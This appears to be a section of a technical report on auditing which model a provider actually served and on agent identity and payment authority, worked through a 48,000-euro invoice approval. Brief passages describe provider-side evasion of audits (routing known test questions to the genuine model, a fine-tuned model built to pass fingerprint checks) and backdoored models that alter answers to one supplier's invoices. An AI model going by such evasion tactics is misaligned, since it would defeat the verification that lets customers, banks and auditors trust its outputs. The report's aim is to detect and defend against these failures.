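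### API-TAIL's likelihood score

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for partial substitution that tolerates honest differences in how providers serve a model. The test relies on the fact that a provider's settings affect all its answers, while partial substitution affects only some.

The auditor runs the genuine model locally and has it read each answer from the service. At each token, a program calculates the surprisal, s, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. It subtracts the surprisal the model would expect on average at that point, H, and adds up the differences over the whole answer. It then divides by the standard deviation expected for that sum:

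z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

Here σ² is the variance of the surprisal at each token. A score near 0 means the answer is typical of the genuine model, and a high score means the genuine model would rarely write it.

The program next finds a single temperature at which the whole batch's scores add up to roughly zero. This removes most of the shift that an honest provider's settings cause. The program then counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the service if the count exceeds a limit. To set the limit, Mei and colleagues ran the same procedure on genuine answers generated under 16 to 19 different settings. In one set of trials, the limit was 7 out of 200 answers.

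API-TAIL was tested on 143,955 responses, including responses from 26 honest endpoints for two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. The false-alarm rate was 6.9 per cent at the worst endpoint and below 1 per cent at most of the others. To simulate cheating, some answers were replaced with real answers from other models. With 10 per cent of answers replaced and 200 requests, API-TAIL detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and test conditions. Model Equality Testing, adjusted to tolerate the same honest settings, never detected it in the short-answer trials that compared the two methods.

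Detection depended heavily on the substitute. These are the results for Qwen3.8-27B with 200 requests and answers of up to 400 tokens:

| Substitute | 5% substituted | 10% substituted | 25% substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Smaller model of the same family | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Previous release, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Previous release, from the developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

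The last two rows concern the same model, so the way a service runs a substitute can hide it. In nearly every audit, API-TAIL also passed three Qwen endpoints that used 4-bit weights, so a provider could probably compress this model further without being caught. Because the auditor needs the genuine model's weights, outsiders cannot use the method to check a service that sells a closed model such as Claude.

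### From sampling a substitute to detecting one

Suppose a provider sends 5 per cent of requests, chosen at random, to a cheaper model. Each response has a 95 per cent chance of being genuine, so the chance that 60 sampled responses include at least one substitute is

1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup> ≈ 0.954

or about 95 per cent. The chance of detecting the substitution is lower, because the auditor also has to recognise the substitute's response. If the test finds only half of such responses odd, the chance that at least one stands out falls to 1 − 0.975<sup>60</sup>, or 78 per cent.

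Genuine responses can look odd too. If 1 per cent of them do, an auditor who flags a provider over a single odd response will wrongly flag an honest one 45 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99<sup>60</sup>). Requiring three odd responses cuts this to about 2 per cent, but it also cuts the chance of catching the dishonest provider to about 34 per cent, even though the auditor has a 95 per cent chance of sampling at least one substitute.

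Sending more requests makes substitution easier to detect, and the number an auditor needs depends on how distinctive the substitute model's responses are. Zhang, Zhang and Qin show that halving the share of substituted responses roughly doubles the number of requests needed when genuine responses almost never look odd, and quadruples it when the two models' responses overlap heavily.

These calculations assume the provider treats test requests like any others. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises known test questions and sends only those to the genuine model. A request for a random number is easy to recognise. KBF's questions can be replaced with fresh ones, and API-TAIL works with ordinary prompts. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite GhostPrint, a project that fine-tuned a weaker model to pass fingerprint audits.

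### Auditing the payment provider

The bank cannot run any of these tests, because it receives payment instructions and has no access to the model. The firm is better placed than most customers to run them. It has the weights of the file it delivered, so it can use API-TAIL, and it can fix the temperature and instructions in its contract, which leaves fewer legitimate reasons for outputs to differ. It should mix old invoices in with the live ones and ask for a written reason with each decision, since the single word "approved" would look much the same from any model.

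The firm should also repeat the test, because a provider may change models after passing. In Mei and colleagues' tests, the service charges for 200 requests were under 16 cents, so weekly audits would be affordable. At the worst false-alarm rate they measured, 6.9 per cent, weekly audits would wrongly flag an honest provider three or four times a year, so the firm should rerun a failed test before accusing the provider.

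Over many calls, such audits could expose a provider that regularly used a cheaper model, but they could not certify which model approved the 48,000-euro invoice. If the firm found that a tenth of the provider's answers came from another model, it still could not reliably tell whether this approval was one of them. Scoring the approval on its own would not settle the question, because some genuine answers look odd and many substituted ones look ordinary. The firm can put a dated test result in the execution field of the payment record, but evidence about this output has to come from the machine that produced it.

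## Producing evidence of which model ran

A provider can sign an output, keep records that let someone repeat the computation, run the model on trusted hardware, or attach a mathematical proof of the computation. Each of these methods can give evidence about a single output, such as the approval of the 48,000-euro invoice, whereas statistical audits of a service are based on many requests. The methods differ in whom the verifier has to trust, what resources they require, and how they fail.

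### The provider's signature

Flores (2026), in *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, proposes a format in which a provider signs every response. AIRP stands for Accountable Inference Reputation Protocol. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft that expires in February 2027. The signature, which Flores calls a seal, covers these fields:

| Field | Entry for the payment approval |
|---|---|
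| Provider | The provider's registered name |
| Model | The name of the payment model |
| Request digest | A SHA-256 hash of the request that the provider received |
| Exchange identifier | A random value that the firm sent with the request |
| Time | When the provider signed |
| Register entry, key label and algorithm | Where to find the public key, and how to use it |
| Content | The exact bytes of the response |

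The exchange identifier prevents an attacker from reusing an old response. The firm's software picks a new random value for each request and rejects a seal that contains any other value. Without this check, an attacker could answer a new invoice with a genuine approval saved from last month. The time in the seal provides a second, weaker check. Flores recommends rejecting a seal dated more than five minutes before or after the response arrived.

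The request digest lets the firm detect changes made to its request on the way to the provider. Suppose an intruder replaces the invoice in the request with a different one. The provider approves that invoice and signs its answer in good faith, so the seal is valid. The firm can hash the request it sent and see that the result differs from the digest. Flores has the software report this difference without rejecting the response, because legitimate intermediaries often add instructions or documents to a request.

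The model field contains a name, so if a provider uses one name for several versions, the seal can't distinguish between them. Flores recommends a separate name for each fixed set of weights. The firm could require the provider to use the hash of the quantised file as the name, which would link the seal directly to the lineage certificate.

Many services stream a response piece by piece, and the provider then has to specify which pieces the signature covers. The two specifications in the draft cover only the text written for the user and omit reasoning and the arguments of tool calls, which leaves a gap for agents that act through tools. The payment agent approves an invoice through a tool call, whose arguments include the amount and the supplier's account number. The signature on a streamed response could therefore cover the sentence "I have approved the invoice" but not the account number.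 When a provider sends the response in one piece, the signature covers all of it, so the firm should turn streaming off for approvals.

The firm's software looks up the provider's public key in a signed register that lists each provider's keys, models and server addresses. The provider also publishes a hash of its keys under its own internet domain, so an attacker who stole the register's signing key would also need control of that domain to pass off new keys as the provider's. If a provider declares in the register that it signs everything, verifiers treat a missing seal as a failure.

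That declaration limits what a dishonest reseller can do. If a customer pays for model X and the reseller uses the cheaper model Y, the reseller can remove the seal, but verifiers will notice that it is missing. It cannot forge a seal without the provider's key. If it passes on the genuine seal, the customer will see the name Y.

None of this stops the provider from lying. A provider that runs model Y but signs the name X still produces a valid seal, and Flores stresses that a seal is no evidence that the named model did the computation. But the customer then holds a signed false statement that the provider will find hard to disown. The provider can get out of this by reporting that its key was stolen. Verifiers must then reject every seal made with that key, including old ones, and outsiders cannot tell a real theft from a false report. Flores advises customers to keep the result of their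 original check and a copy of the register they used.

Signing adds almost no computation, since each response needs only one or two signatures. Even so, Flores knew of no provider that signed its responses in August 2026, and no public register was operating. Anthropic already attaches a signature to Claude's reasoning blocks, but the bank cannot check it. The signature only lets Anthropic's servers recognise a genuine block when a customer sends it back in a later request.

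### Running the model again

To catch a false seal, someone has to check the computation. In a replay, a verifier gives the named model the recorded input and settings, then compares the new answer with the recorded one. The firm can do this because it has the weights and wrote the request itself, so it doesn't need the provider's account of the request. If the model were closed, only its owner and licensed hosts could run the replay, and the customer would have to trust one of them.

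Even an honest replay may produce a different answer. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It adds 4 to 1,000, rounds 1,004 to 1,000, adds another 4 and gets 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A server handles requests from many customers in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the additions.

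These differences rarely change a token, according to *LLM-42* (2026). But each token depends on the ones before it, so a single changed token can make the rest of the answer diverge. *MarginGate* (2026) found that the changes happen where the model's two most likely tokens are almost tied. Its method rechecks only those steps with a slower, fully repeatable computation. This made outputs identical from run to run while rechecking 18.56 per cent of the steps for Llama-3.1-8B and 15.05 per cent for Qwen2.5-14B. The method works only when the model always picks its most likely token.

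Other methods tolerate small differences. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compares the recorded answer with a trusted copy of the model one token at a time. At each position, the copy reads the recorded answer up to that point and predicts the next token using the provider's random seed, so one mismatch does not affect later comparisons. An honest provider should produce a few mismatches, and a different model many more. The method distinguished 4-bit versions of a model from the original almost perfectly within 300 output tokens. The provider does no extra work, but it has to use the agreed seed.

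In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider's software saves short fingerprints of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that pass between its layers, as it runs. A verifier with the same model recomputes the activations and compares the fingerprints. Unlike SHA-256 hashes, these fingerprints stay similar when the numbers change slightly, so harmless rounding differences do not cause a mismatch. In tests across several types of processor, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. Checking takes a fraction of the time of the original run because the verifier already has the whole answer and can process its tokens together instead of generating them one by one.

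### How repeatable commercial models are

Commercial services vary widely in how often they repeat themselves. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, sent the same prompts repeatedly to nine models from seven providers, with the temperature set to 0. Zhou measured the share of character positions at which two answers had the same character. These are six of the nine results:

| Model | Average match between its own answers |
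|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.987 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.823 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.617 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.528 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.392 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.169 |

Answers from different models had an average character-by-character match of 0.114. This measure can understate similarity, because one extra word near the start shifts every later character. Zhou also compared the words that answers shared and found an average overlap of 0.710 for the same model and 0.321 for different models. Zhou reached all nine models through OpenRouter, a gateway that can send requests for one model to different hosts, so some of the variation may come from the hosts.

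A customer who replays prompts through such a service has to set a cutoff for what counts as a match. Zhou's best cutoff for character matches was 0.146, so two answers can count as a match even if they differ at 85 per cent of positions. Kimi K2.5's average is just above the cutoff, so many replays would probably fail even when the service did run that model. The firm would get a much clearer result by running its own copy of the payment model with a method such as DiFR.

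### What 100 matching replays establish

A verifier who can't afford to replay every output can check a random sample. Let d be the share of outputs that would fail a replay. If the sampled outputs are independent, the chance that 100 of them all match is (1 − d)<sup>100</sup>. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

d = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/100</sup> ≈ 0.0295

After 100 matches in a row, the verifier can say with 95 per cent confidence that at most about 3 per cent of outputs would fail, because a higher failure rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of producing such a run. Zhou derives the same bound and tabulates it at 99 per cent confidence, where 100 matches limit the failure rate to 4.5 per cent.

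For a firm that approves 10,000 invoices a year, a 3 per cent limit still allows up to 295 approvals that would have failed a replay. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 matching replays. Replaying has an advantage over sending test questions because the verifier can choose the sample after the provider has answered, so the provider cannot tell in advance which answers someone will check.

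The bound covers only differences that the comparison counts as failures. With a cutoff of 0.146, an approval could name the wrong account and still match. An attacker may also need to change only one answer. Zhou tested replay on open models with backdoors and detected the altered model 99.1 per cent of the time with ten prompts. But these backdoors had changed ordinary answers so much that the answers matched the originals at only 0.057 of positions. An attacker who kept ordinary answers the same and changed only the response to one supplier's invoices would be much harder to catch by sampling.

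Replaying the suspicious approval itself avoids the sampling problem. A match shows that the named model would have given the same answer, but doesn't prove that it produced the original. If the replay approves the same amount to the same account, it hardly matters for this payment which model ran, although the firm may still have paid for a model it did not get.

### Trusted hardware

The bank has no copy of the payment model and can't run a replay. Trusted hardware can give it evidence that doesn't depend on having the weights. The evidence is a chain that begins with the company that made the processor:

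1. The chip maker holds a root key. It uses this key to certify a separate attestation key for each processor.
2. When the server starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads. Engineers call this hash a measurement.
3. The measured software hashes the weights file before loading the model.
4. The software creates a new signing key in memory that the rest of the machine cannot read. It asks the processor for a report containing the measurement, the weights hash and the new public key, and the processor signs this report with its attestation key.
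5. The software signs each output, together with a hash of the request, using the new key.

The bank checks the chain in reverse. The output's signature must match the public key in the report, the weights hash must match the lineage certificate, and the measurement must match software that the bank accepts. The processor's signature on the report must lead back to the chip maker's root key. A large model usually runs on a graphics processor (GPU) alongside a main processor, so the bank needs evidence about both.

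A measurement is a hash, so the bank has to know what software it stands for. If the provider publishes the serving software's source code and others can rebuild the software from it exactly, an auditor can confirm which code produces that measurement. The auditor also has to read the code, because a program that hashed one file and then loaded another would still have a stable measurement.

Hardware attestation slows a model down far less than a proof does. Benchmarks on NVIDIA's H100 GPUs have usually measured slowdowns below 10 per cent for language models, mostly from encrypting data that moves between processors. Availability is a bigger obstacle, as Zhou notes that most commercial language-model services do not offer attestation. Anthropic has been researching it under the name "confidential inference", mainly to protect customers' data and its own model weights. A system built for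 secrecy can also show customers which model is running, but only if the operator includes a hash of the weights in the attestation reports and shares them.

The verifier has to trust the chip maker, the measured software and whoever has physical access to the machine. Physical attacks on trusted hardware have exposed attestation keys, and anyone with such a key can sign reports about software that never ran. In the payment example, the provider owns the machine, so the party under suspicion is also best placed to attack it. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) describes the performance of trusted hardware as practical but warns that its security guarantees may not always hold. Ansari rated 20 ways of governing deployed models and judged none adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state.

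### Zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the machine. The provider and the verifier go through three steps.

1. **Commitment.** The provider publishes a short value computed from the weights, such as the root of a Merkle tree. It cannot switch to other weights later without changing this value.
2. **Proof.** After the model answers, the provider expresses the whole computation as equations between integers. It then computes a proof that all the equations hold for the committed weights, this prompt and this output.
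3. **Check.** The verifier tests random combinations of the equations, which takes much less work than running the model.

Random combinations work because an error almost never cancels out. Suppose the provider claims that multiplying a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3) by the vector (3, 4) gives (10, 15). The verifier picks two random numbers, say 5 and 7, and combines the rows: 5 × (2, 1) + 7 × (1, 3) = (17, 26). Multiplying this by the vector gives 17 × 3 + 26 × 4 = 155. Combining the claimed results with the same numbers also gives 5 × 10 + 7 × 15 = 155, so the claim passes. A false claim of (10, 14) would give 148 and fail. When the random numbers can take about two billion values, as in some recent systems, a wrong result passes this test about once in two billion tries. A real proof repeats and combines such tests for every part of the model.

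In a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true, so the provider can keep its weights secret.

Proofs for language models were slow until recently. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 803 seconds to prove 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports a test of another system, DeepProve, on ordinary processors with GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019. Proving 16 tokens took 526 seconds.

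Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, which proves answers from Llama 4 Maverick, a model with about 400 billion parameters. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system for models of about 30 billion parameters and compares it with earlier systems.

| System | Model | Work proved | Time on one GPU |
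|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens, one answer token each | 223 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion | 16,384 tokens | 397.5 seconds |

The times are only roughly comparable because the systems used different GPUs and proved different things, and because Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token.

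By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token, the one the model considers most likely to come next. FlashProve can also check every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard. It does not check random sampling or detect whether the provider cut the reply short. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that proving takes 70 to 95 times as long as running the model. Merbaum and colleagues cite 58.8 seconds to prove a single token on its own and about 21 seconds to check the proof.

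A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the random sampling and the point where the model stopped. Producing the proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation it proves. According to Solberg, a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, is 134.8 mebibytes in size and takes about 19 seconds to check on one processor core. But Sable is not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a little about the model's weights, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal them completely, so Solberg intends the system for auditors of open-weight models.

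Both systems require the provider to serve a version of the model that uses only integers, because a proof requires one exact answer and the rounding of floating-point numbers, which ordinary models use, depends on the order of operations. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose a different next token from the original at 13.7 per cent of positions. FlashProve's version of Llama 4 Maverick differed from the original at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another. A different token often leaves the meaning unchanged. On two Qwen3 models, Sable's integer version scored within 1.7 percentage points of the original on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

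According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the start-up Attestable currently has the same restriction, along with a limit of 16,000 tokens. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids the integer version by proving that each rounding step in the normal computation stayed within set limits. But this method is slow, taking 450 seconds of GPU time to produce a proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller than Sable's.

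A proof refers to the committed weights, so someone still has to connect the commitment to a named model. With Sable, anyone who has the weights can recompute the commitment and check that it matches. FlashProve's commitment hides the weights, so an outsider needs a signed statement that it belongs to the model in question. The verifier also depends on the proof software. The FlashProve team proved the protocol correct in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but only tested the programs that implement the protocol.

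### Cheaper checks on the computation

Other systems check less of the computation or require more work from the customer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a run, then reveals those along one path through the network. Committing to a run of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388.3 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. The check covers only the revealed path, so it could miss a change elsewhere.

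In Maverick, the system of Merbaum and colleagues, the provider does the large matrix multiplications and streams the results to the customer, who checks them with random combinations and does the rest of the computation. This adds almost no work for the provider, and a laptop can receive checked answers from the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 at 7 to 15 tokens per second. The system requires public weights and a fast connection; the tests used 1 gigabit per second.

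These checks have uses beyond billing disputes. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that participants gave considerable attention to proving which version of a model is running. With such proof, an auditor could tell whether a service still runs the version that outside evaluators tested or a modified one to which their results no longer apply.

### Evidence for the payment approval

| Evidence | Whom or what the verifier trusts | Cost | How it can fail |
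|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's signature | The provider | One or two signatures per response | The provider signs a false model name |
| Replay | Whoever runs the replay, and the recorded input | At most one extra run per output checked | A loose comparison misses a small but important change |
| Trusted hardware | The chip maker, the measured software and the machine's physical security | Usually a slowdown below 10 per cent, plus special hardware | Someone extracts an attestation key or exploits a flaw in the software |
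| Cryptographic proof | The proof software, and the link between the commitment and the model | About 40 to 95 times the computation | A software error accepts a false proof |

For its payment agent, the firm's best choice today is to combine a signature on every approval with replay. The firm should require the provider to return each approval in one piece, with the quantised file's hash as the model name. The firm should also store its request, the settings and the random seed. Most large invoices can wait a minute, so the firm can replay every approval above, say, 10,000 euros before the bank pays, and a random sample of the rest. The replayed amount, supplier and account number should match the original exactly, but the written reason can differ slightly.

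Only a replay can reveal that the model named in a signed approval is not the one that ran. The signature then makes it hard for the provider to deny that it sent that response and named that model. Because the firm has an interest in the result, an auditor should hold a copy of the weights and run the replay for any disputed payment.

The bank has to rely on the auditor's result or on trusted hardware. If the provider offers hardware attestation, the firm should ask for it and pass the reports on to the bank. A proof would give the bank stronger evidence and would cost a few cents for a 48,000-euro payment. But the firm would have to convert its fine-tuned model to an integer version, test it again and add the conversion to the lineage certificate. It would also need a provider willing to run software that is only weeks old.

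The firm can now fill in the payment record's execution field with the provider's signed response, which includes the quantised file's hash, and a signed result of the replay.

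## Identifying the agent and stating whose authority it acts under

The payment record now has evidence of which model approved the invoice, but a stranger with a copy of the same model could send the bank an equally well-attested instruction. Before it pays, the bank has to connect the instruction to an agent, connect the agent to the firm, and check whether the firm had authorized the agent to make this payment.

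### Model, product, instance, operator and principal

The phrase "the payment agent" can refer to several things, each with its own identity.

| Identity | In the payment example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The quantised file, named by its hash | Does a known flaw affect it? |
| Software product | One version of the agent's code, prompt and tools | Which instructions was it following? |
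| Running instance | The process that handled this invoice | Which process should staff stop? |
| Operator | The firm for the agent, the provider for the model's server | Who can stop it? |
| Principal | The firm, acting through its manager | Who has to pay? |

One model can run in many products, and one product can run as thousands of instances. Here, the firm is both operator and principal. If it rented the agent from an accounting service, the service would be the operator, but the firm would still be the principal.

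Hashes identify the model and the product well enough. Instances are harder to tell apart because anyone who copies an agent's files and keys gets an agent that looks identical. SPIFFE is a set of specifications for identifying running programs. Before issuing a certificate to a process, SPIFFE software checks details such as which user account started it and the hash of its packaged code. A rogue program on the same server therefore can't get a payment agent's certificate just by asking for it.

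Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9 per cent of organisations give agents their own identities, while the others use shared keys or employees' credentials. If the payment agent logs in as the manager, the bank's log will show the manager, and nobody can tell later whether the manager or the agent approved the invoice.

### From agent IDs to signed agent cards

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues proposed an identifier for each instance of an AI system, even a single chat session, which others could use to look up information such as the system's safety certifications. In 2025, South, Marro, Hardjono and colleagues focused more on authority. In *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees a worldwide system of company identifiers, summarises their argument that agents need authentication (confirming who they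 are), authorisation (deciding what they may do) and records that all parties can inspect.

Many agents now identify themselves with an "agent card". In A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, the card is a file that lists the agent's name, address, skills and login requirements. The publisher can sign the card, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that no third party vouches for its contents, including which model the agent uses.

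Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes software that adds build provenance to these cards. An intruder who can edit a company's stored cards could redirect other agents' messages to a malicious address. Checking only the running program would not reveal this, because the genuine program would be presenting the false card. The software therefore makes two checks. It verifies a Sigstore signature, made at build time, that shows which release process and code repository produced the card, and it uses SPIFFE to confirm that the card matches the program presenting it.

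According to Red Hat, neither check shows that the agent has the skills its card lists. The software accepts cards with no build-time signature so that teams can adopt signing gradually. An intruder might therefore get past the build-time check by replacing a signed card with an unsigned one.

### How an agent gets permission

An agent needs evidence of its authority as well as its identity, just as an employee needs more than a badge to show that they may sign a contract. Online services usually rely on OAuth 2.0 for this, the standard that lets someone, for example, give an app access to their calendar without sharing a password. If the bank used it for the payment agent, the process would have four steps.

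1. The agent sends the manager to the bank's authorisation server with a request for specific access.
2. The manager logs in to that server and approves the request.
3. The agent proves its own identity to the server and receives an access token.
4. The agent presents the token with each payment instruction.

The token can list the agent and the manager in separate fields, so the bank can log that the agent acted on the manager's behalf.

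*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains how to combine OAuth with identities for running programs, in an overall model called AIMS (Agent Identity Management System). Under its rules, the language model must never have access to the agent's credentials, because an attacker could trick it into revealing them. The authorisation server must itself grant permission for an action, for example after sending a request to the manager's phone. Clicking "approve" in the agent's own window is not enough.

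Under AIMS, a service that accepts a token can also exchange it for a narrower "transaction token" before passing the request between its internal systems. The new token is tied to one transaction, so a thief who finds it in a log can't use it to pay a larger amount.

AIMS does not specify how to turn a task into permissions. The manager might tell the agent to "pay our routine supplier bills", and a person or program must then convert this into a list of permitted actions and limits. If the list is too broad, later checks will allow actions the manager did not intend, even if every check works correctly.

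### Linking an agent to a company

The bank also needs to know that the manager can act for the firm. A Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a standard international code that identifies one organisation. The verifiable LEI (vLEI) adds signed credentials. *AGTP-LEI* (2026) explains that GLEIF is the root of trust, accredited issuers give credentials to organisations, and further credentials identify people's roles within them.

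GLEIF proposes adding an Agent Mandate Credential below these. A finance director with a role credential would sign a mandate that lists what an agent may do, within what limits, with which counterparties and for how long. The agent would send the whole chain of credentials with each payment instruction. A payment company would then check the signatures, confirm that nobody had revoked the mandate, and compare the payment with its terms.

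The mandate credential has no agreed format yet, and GLEIF has an interest in promoting a scheme built on its own identifiers. Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance* reports that GLEIF and the Bank for International Settlements tested the vLEI, but the test covered credentials for companies rather than for agents.

### Proving authority without naming the person

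The bank needs to know that the firm has agreed to be bound, but it may not need the manager's name. Selective disclosure lets the firm hide the name without weakening the signature. For each field, such as "approver: A. Keller", the firm's software picks a long random value and hashes it together with the field. The firm signs the list of hashes. The agent shows the bank only the fields the bank needs, along with their random values, and the bank hashes them and checks that the results are in the signed list. If the hashes didn't include random values, the bank could discover the name by hashing the field with each employee's name and looking for a match.

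A zero-knowledge proof can reveal even less. For example, the agent could prove that it holds a valid credential with a limit of at least 48,000 euros without showing the exact limit.

GLEIF argues that agreeing on a universal identity for agents may take a long time, and that proof of who controls an agent and what it may do could be enough until then. The firm should still keep the full document, since an auditor who suspects the manager of fraud will need the name.

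### Standards, drafts and proposals

Many groups are working on these problems, but few of their proposals are standards. AIMS began as a draft from individuals. WIMSE, the IETF's working group on the identity of running programs, has since adopted it and replaced it with the group's own draft. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on a document, not that it has approved the contents. According to IETF minutes (2026), one participant at a June meeting wanted the group to take up the work but compared the draft to a "shopping list of standards" and found its treatment of authorisation unclear.

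Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, notes that two unrelated proposals are both called AAuth. Dick Hardt's proposal is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, while the one by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White would extend OAuth. *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026), whose authors include staff of Anthropic and OpenAI, covers agents that act on their own behalf and excludes those that act for a user. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026) combines several OAuth extensions, including evidence of the user's consent.

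Another proposal, KYA-OS, puts an agent's identity and delegated powers into signed credentials that other organisations can check without prior arrangement. The identity company Vouched donated it in March 2026, and a task force is developing it, according to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026).

NIST, the US standards agency, published a concept paper on agent identity in February 2026. Otsuka and colleagues list its five subjects as authentication, authorisation, proof of who did what, controls on prompt injection, and governance. They found that the concept paper gave no guidance on implementation.

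| Work | Status |
|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0, LEI | Published standards |
| SPIFFE | Published specifications, widely deployed |
| vLEI | GLEIF's own credential scheme |
| AIMS | Draft adopted by an IETF working group |
| Hardt's AAuth | Proposal, now an input to OpenID Foundation work |
| Rosenberg and White's AAuth, *Workload Authorization Grant*, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* | Individual drafts |
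| KYA-OS | Donated specification, in development |
| Agent Mandate Credential | Proposal in a working paper |
| NIST's work | Concept paper |

### The fields of a legitimacy reference

Together, these documents suggest what the delegation behind a legitimacy reference should contain.

| Field | Entry for the payment agent | Purpose of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The firm's LEI | Identifies who is bound |
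| Delegate | The agent's public key | Stops anyone without the private key from using the delegation |
| Permitted action | Approve and send supplier payments | Excludes other uses, such as payroll |
| Limits | 50,000 euros per invoice, listed suppliers only | Caps the possible loss |
| Purpose | Pay for goods received under a purchase order | Helps to judge unusual cases |
| Expiry | 31 December 2026 | Ends forgotten delegations |
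| Approval | The manager's signature and role credential | Shows who granted the power |
| Policy version | Hash of the firm's payment policy | Fixes the rules that applied |
| Revocation address | A web address run by the firm | Lets the bank ask whether the delegation is still valid |

The reference can be just the delegation's hash and an address where authorised parties can fetch the delegation. The hash prevents the firm from quietly replacing the delegation with a narrower one after a dispute begins.

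A public key identifies the agent, but not its prompt or tools. The firm could add a hash of the agent's configuration to the delegate field, so that a change to the prompt would require a new delegation. The bank would then need proof that this configuration was running when the agent made the payment, which GLEIF lists as an open problem.

The approval field may need more than one signature. GLEIF notes that companies commonly have one person prepare a payment and another approve it, and may require several approvals for large amounts. Each signer must also have had the authority they delegated.

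The policy version matters most to auditors. If the firm tightens its rules in March, an auditor in June still has to judge a January payment by January's rules. Purpose is the hardest field for software to apply. A program can check that an invoice matches a purchase order, but it can't easily decide whether the firm needed the goods.

Once the manager has signed such a delegation, the firm can put its hash and address in the authority field of the payment record.

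### A signed payment mandate

According to GLEIF, Visa and Mastercard have processed purchases by agents in production since December 2025. Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 with a group of payment companies. AP2 is a protocol, not a payment network, and its public specification shows in detail how a signed mandate can work.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* distinguishes an "open" mandate, which sets conditions for a future purchase, from a "closed" mandate, which covers one exact purchase.

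1. The agent drafts an open mandate with conditions such as a budget and the permitted means of payment. It includes the agent's public key, and AP2 recommends an expiry time as short as the task allows.
2. Separate software that uses no language model shows the draft to the user and obtains a signature.
3. The agent chooses the goods, and the merchant signs the final order.
4. The agent signs a closed mandate that contains a hash of that order.
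5. The merchant checks that the order meets the user's conditions. The company that supplies the payment details makes the same check on the payment.
6. Both sides return signed receipts, which can later serve as evidence in a dispute.

AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker, so ordinary code, not a language model, must make these checks. The payment side needs to see only a hash of the order. The merchant's signature includes a random element so that nobody can work out the order's contents by hashing likely shopping baskets.

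Under this design, the manager would sign an open mandate and the supplier would sign the invoice. The agent would then sign a closed mandate for 48,000 euros, and the bank would check it against the manager's conditions before releasing the money.

### Two payments of 30,000 euros

The 48,000-euro payment is within the 50,000-euro cap. But if a supplier splits a 60,000-euro bill into two 30,000-euro invoices, each payment also passes the check, even though the manager meant to review anything above 50,000 euros. The signature and the arithmetic are correct, but the limit doesn't match what the manager intended.

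AP2 has a rule that would help limit each open mandate to one purchase: an agent may not present the mandate again unless the earlier attempt was rejected. But the rule relies on the agent to comply, and the agent may be the attacker. Two merchants who each receive the same mandate can't tell that it was reused, so a party that sees both payments has to keep a record of the mandates it has accepted. The manager would also have to sign a new mandate for every invoice, which would remove much of the benefit of using an agent.

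A standing delegation needs a limit on the total as well. The manager could allow up to 50,000 euros per supplier in any 30 days. After the first payment, 20,000 would remain, so the second would go to the manager for approval. Two genuine orders would also trigger this review, which would cause a short delay. A limit that resets on the first of each month would be weaker, because the agent could pay 30,000 on the last day of one month and another 30,000 the next day.

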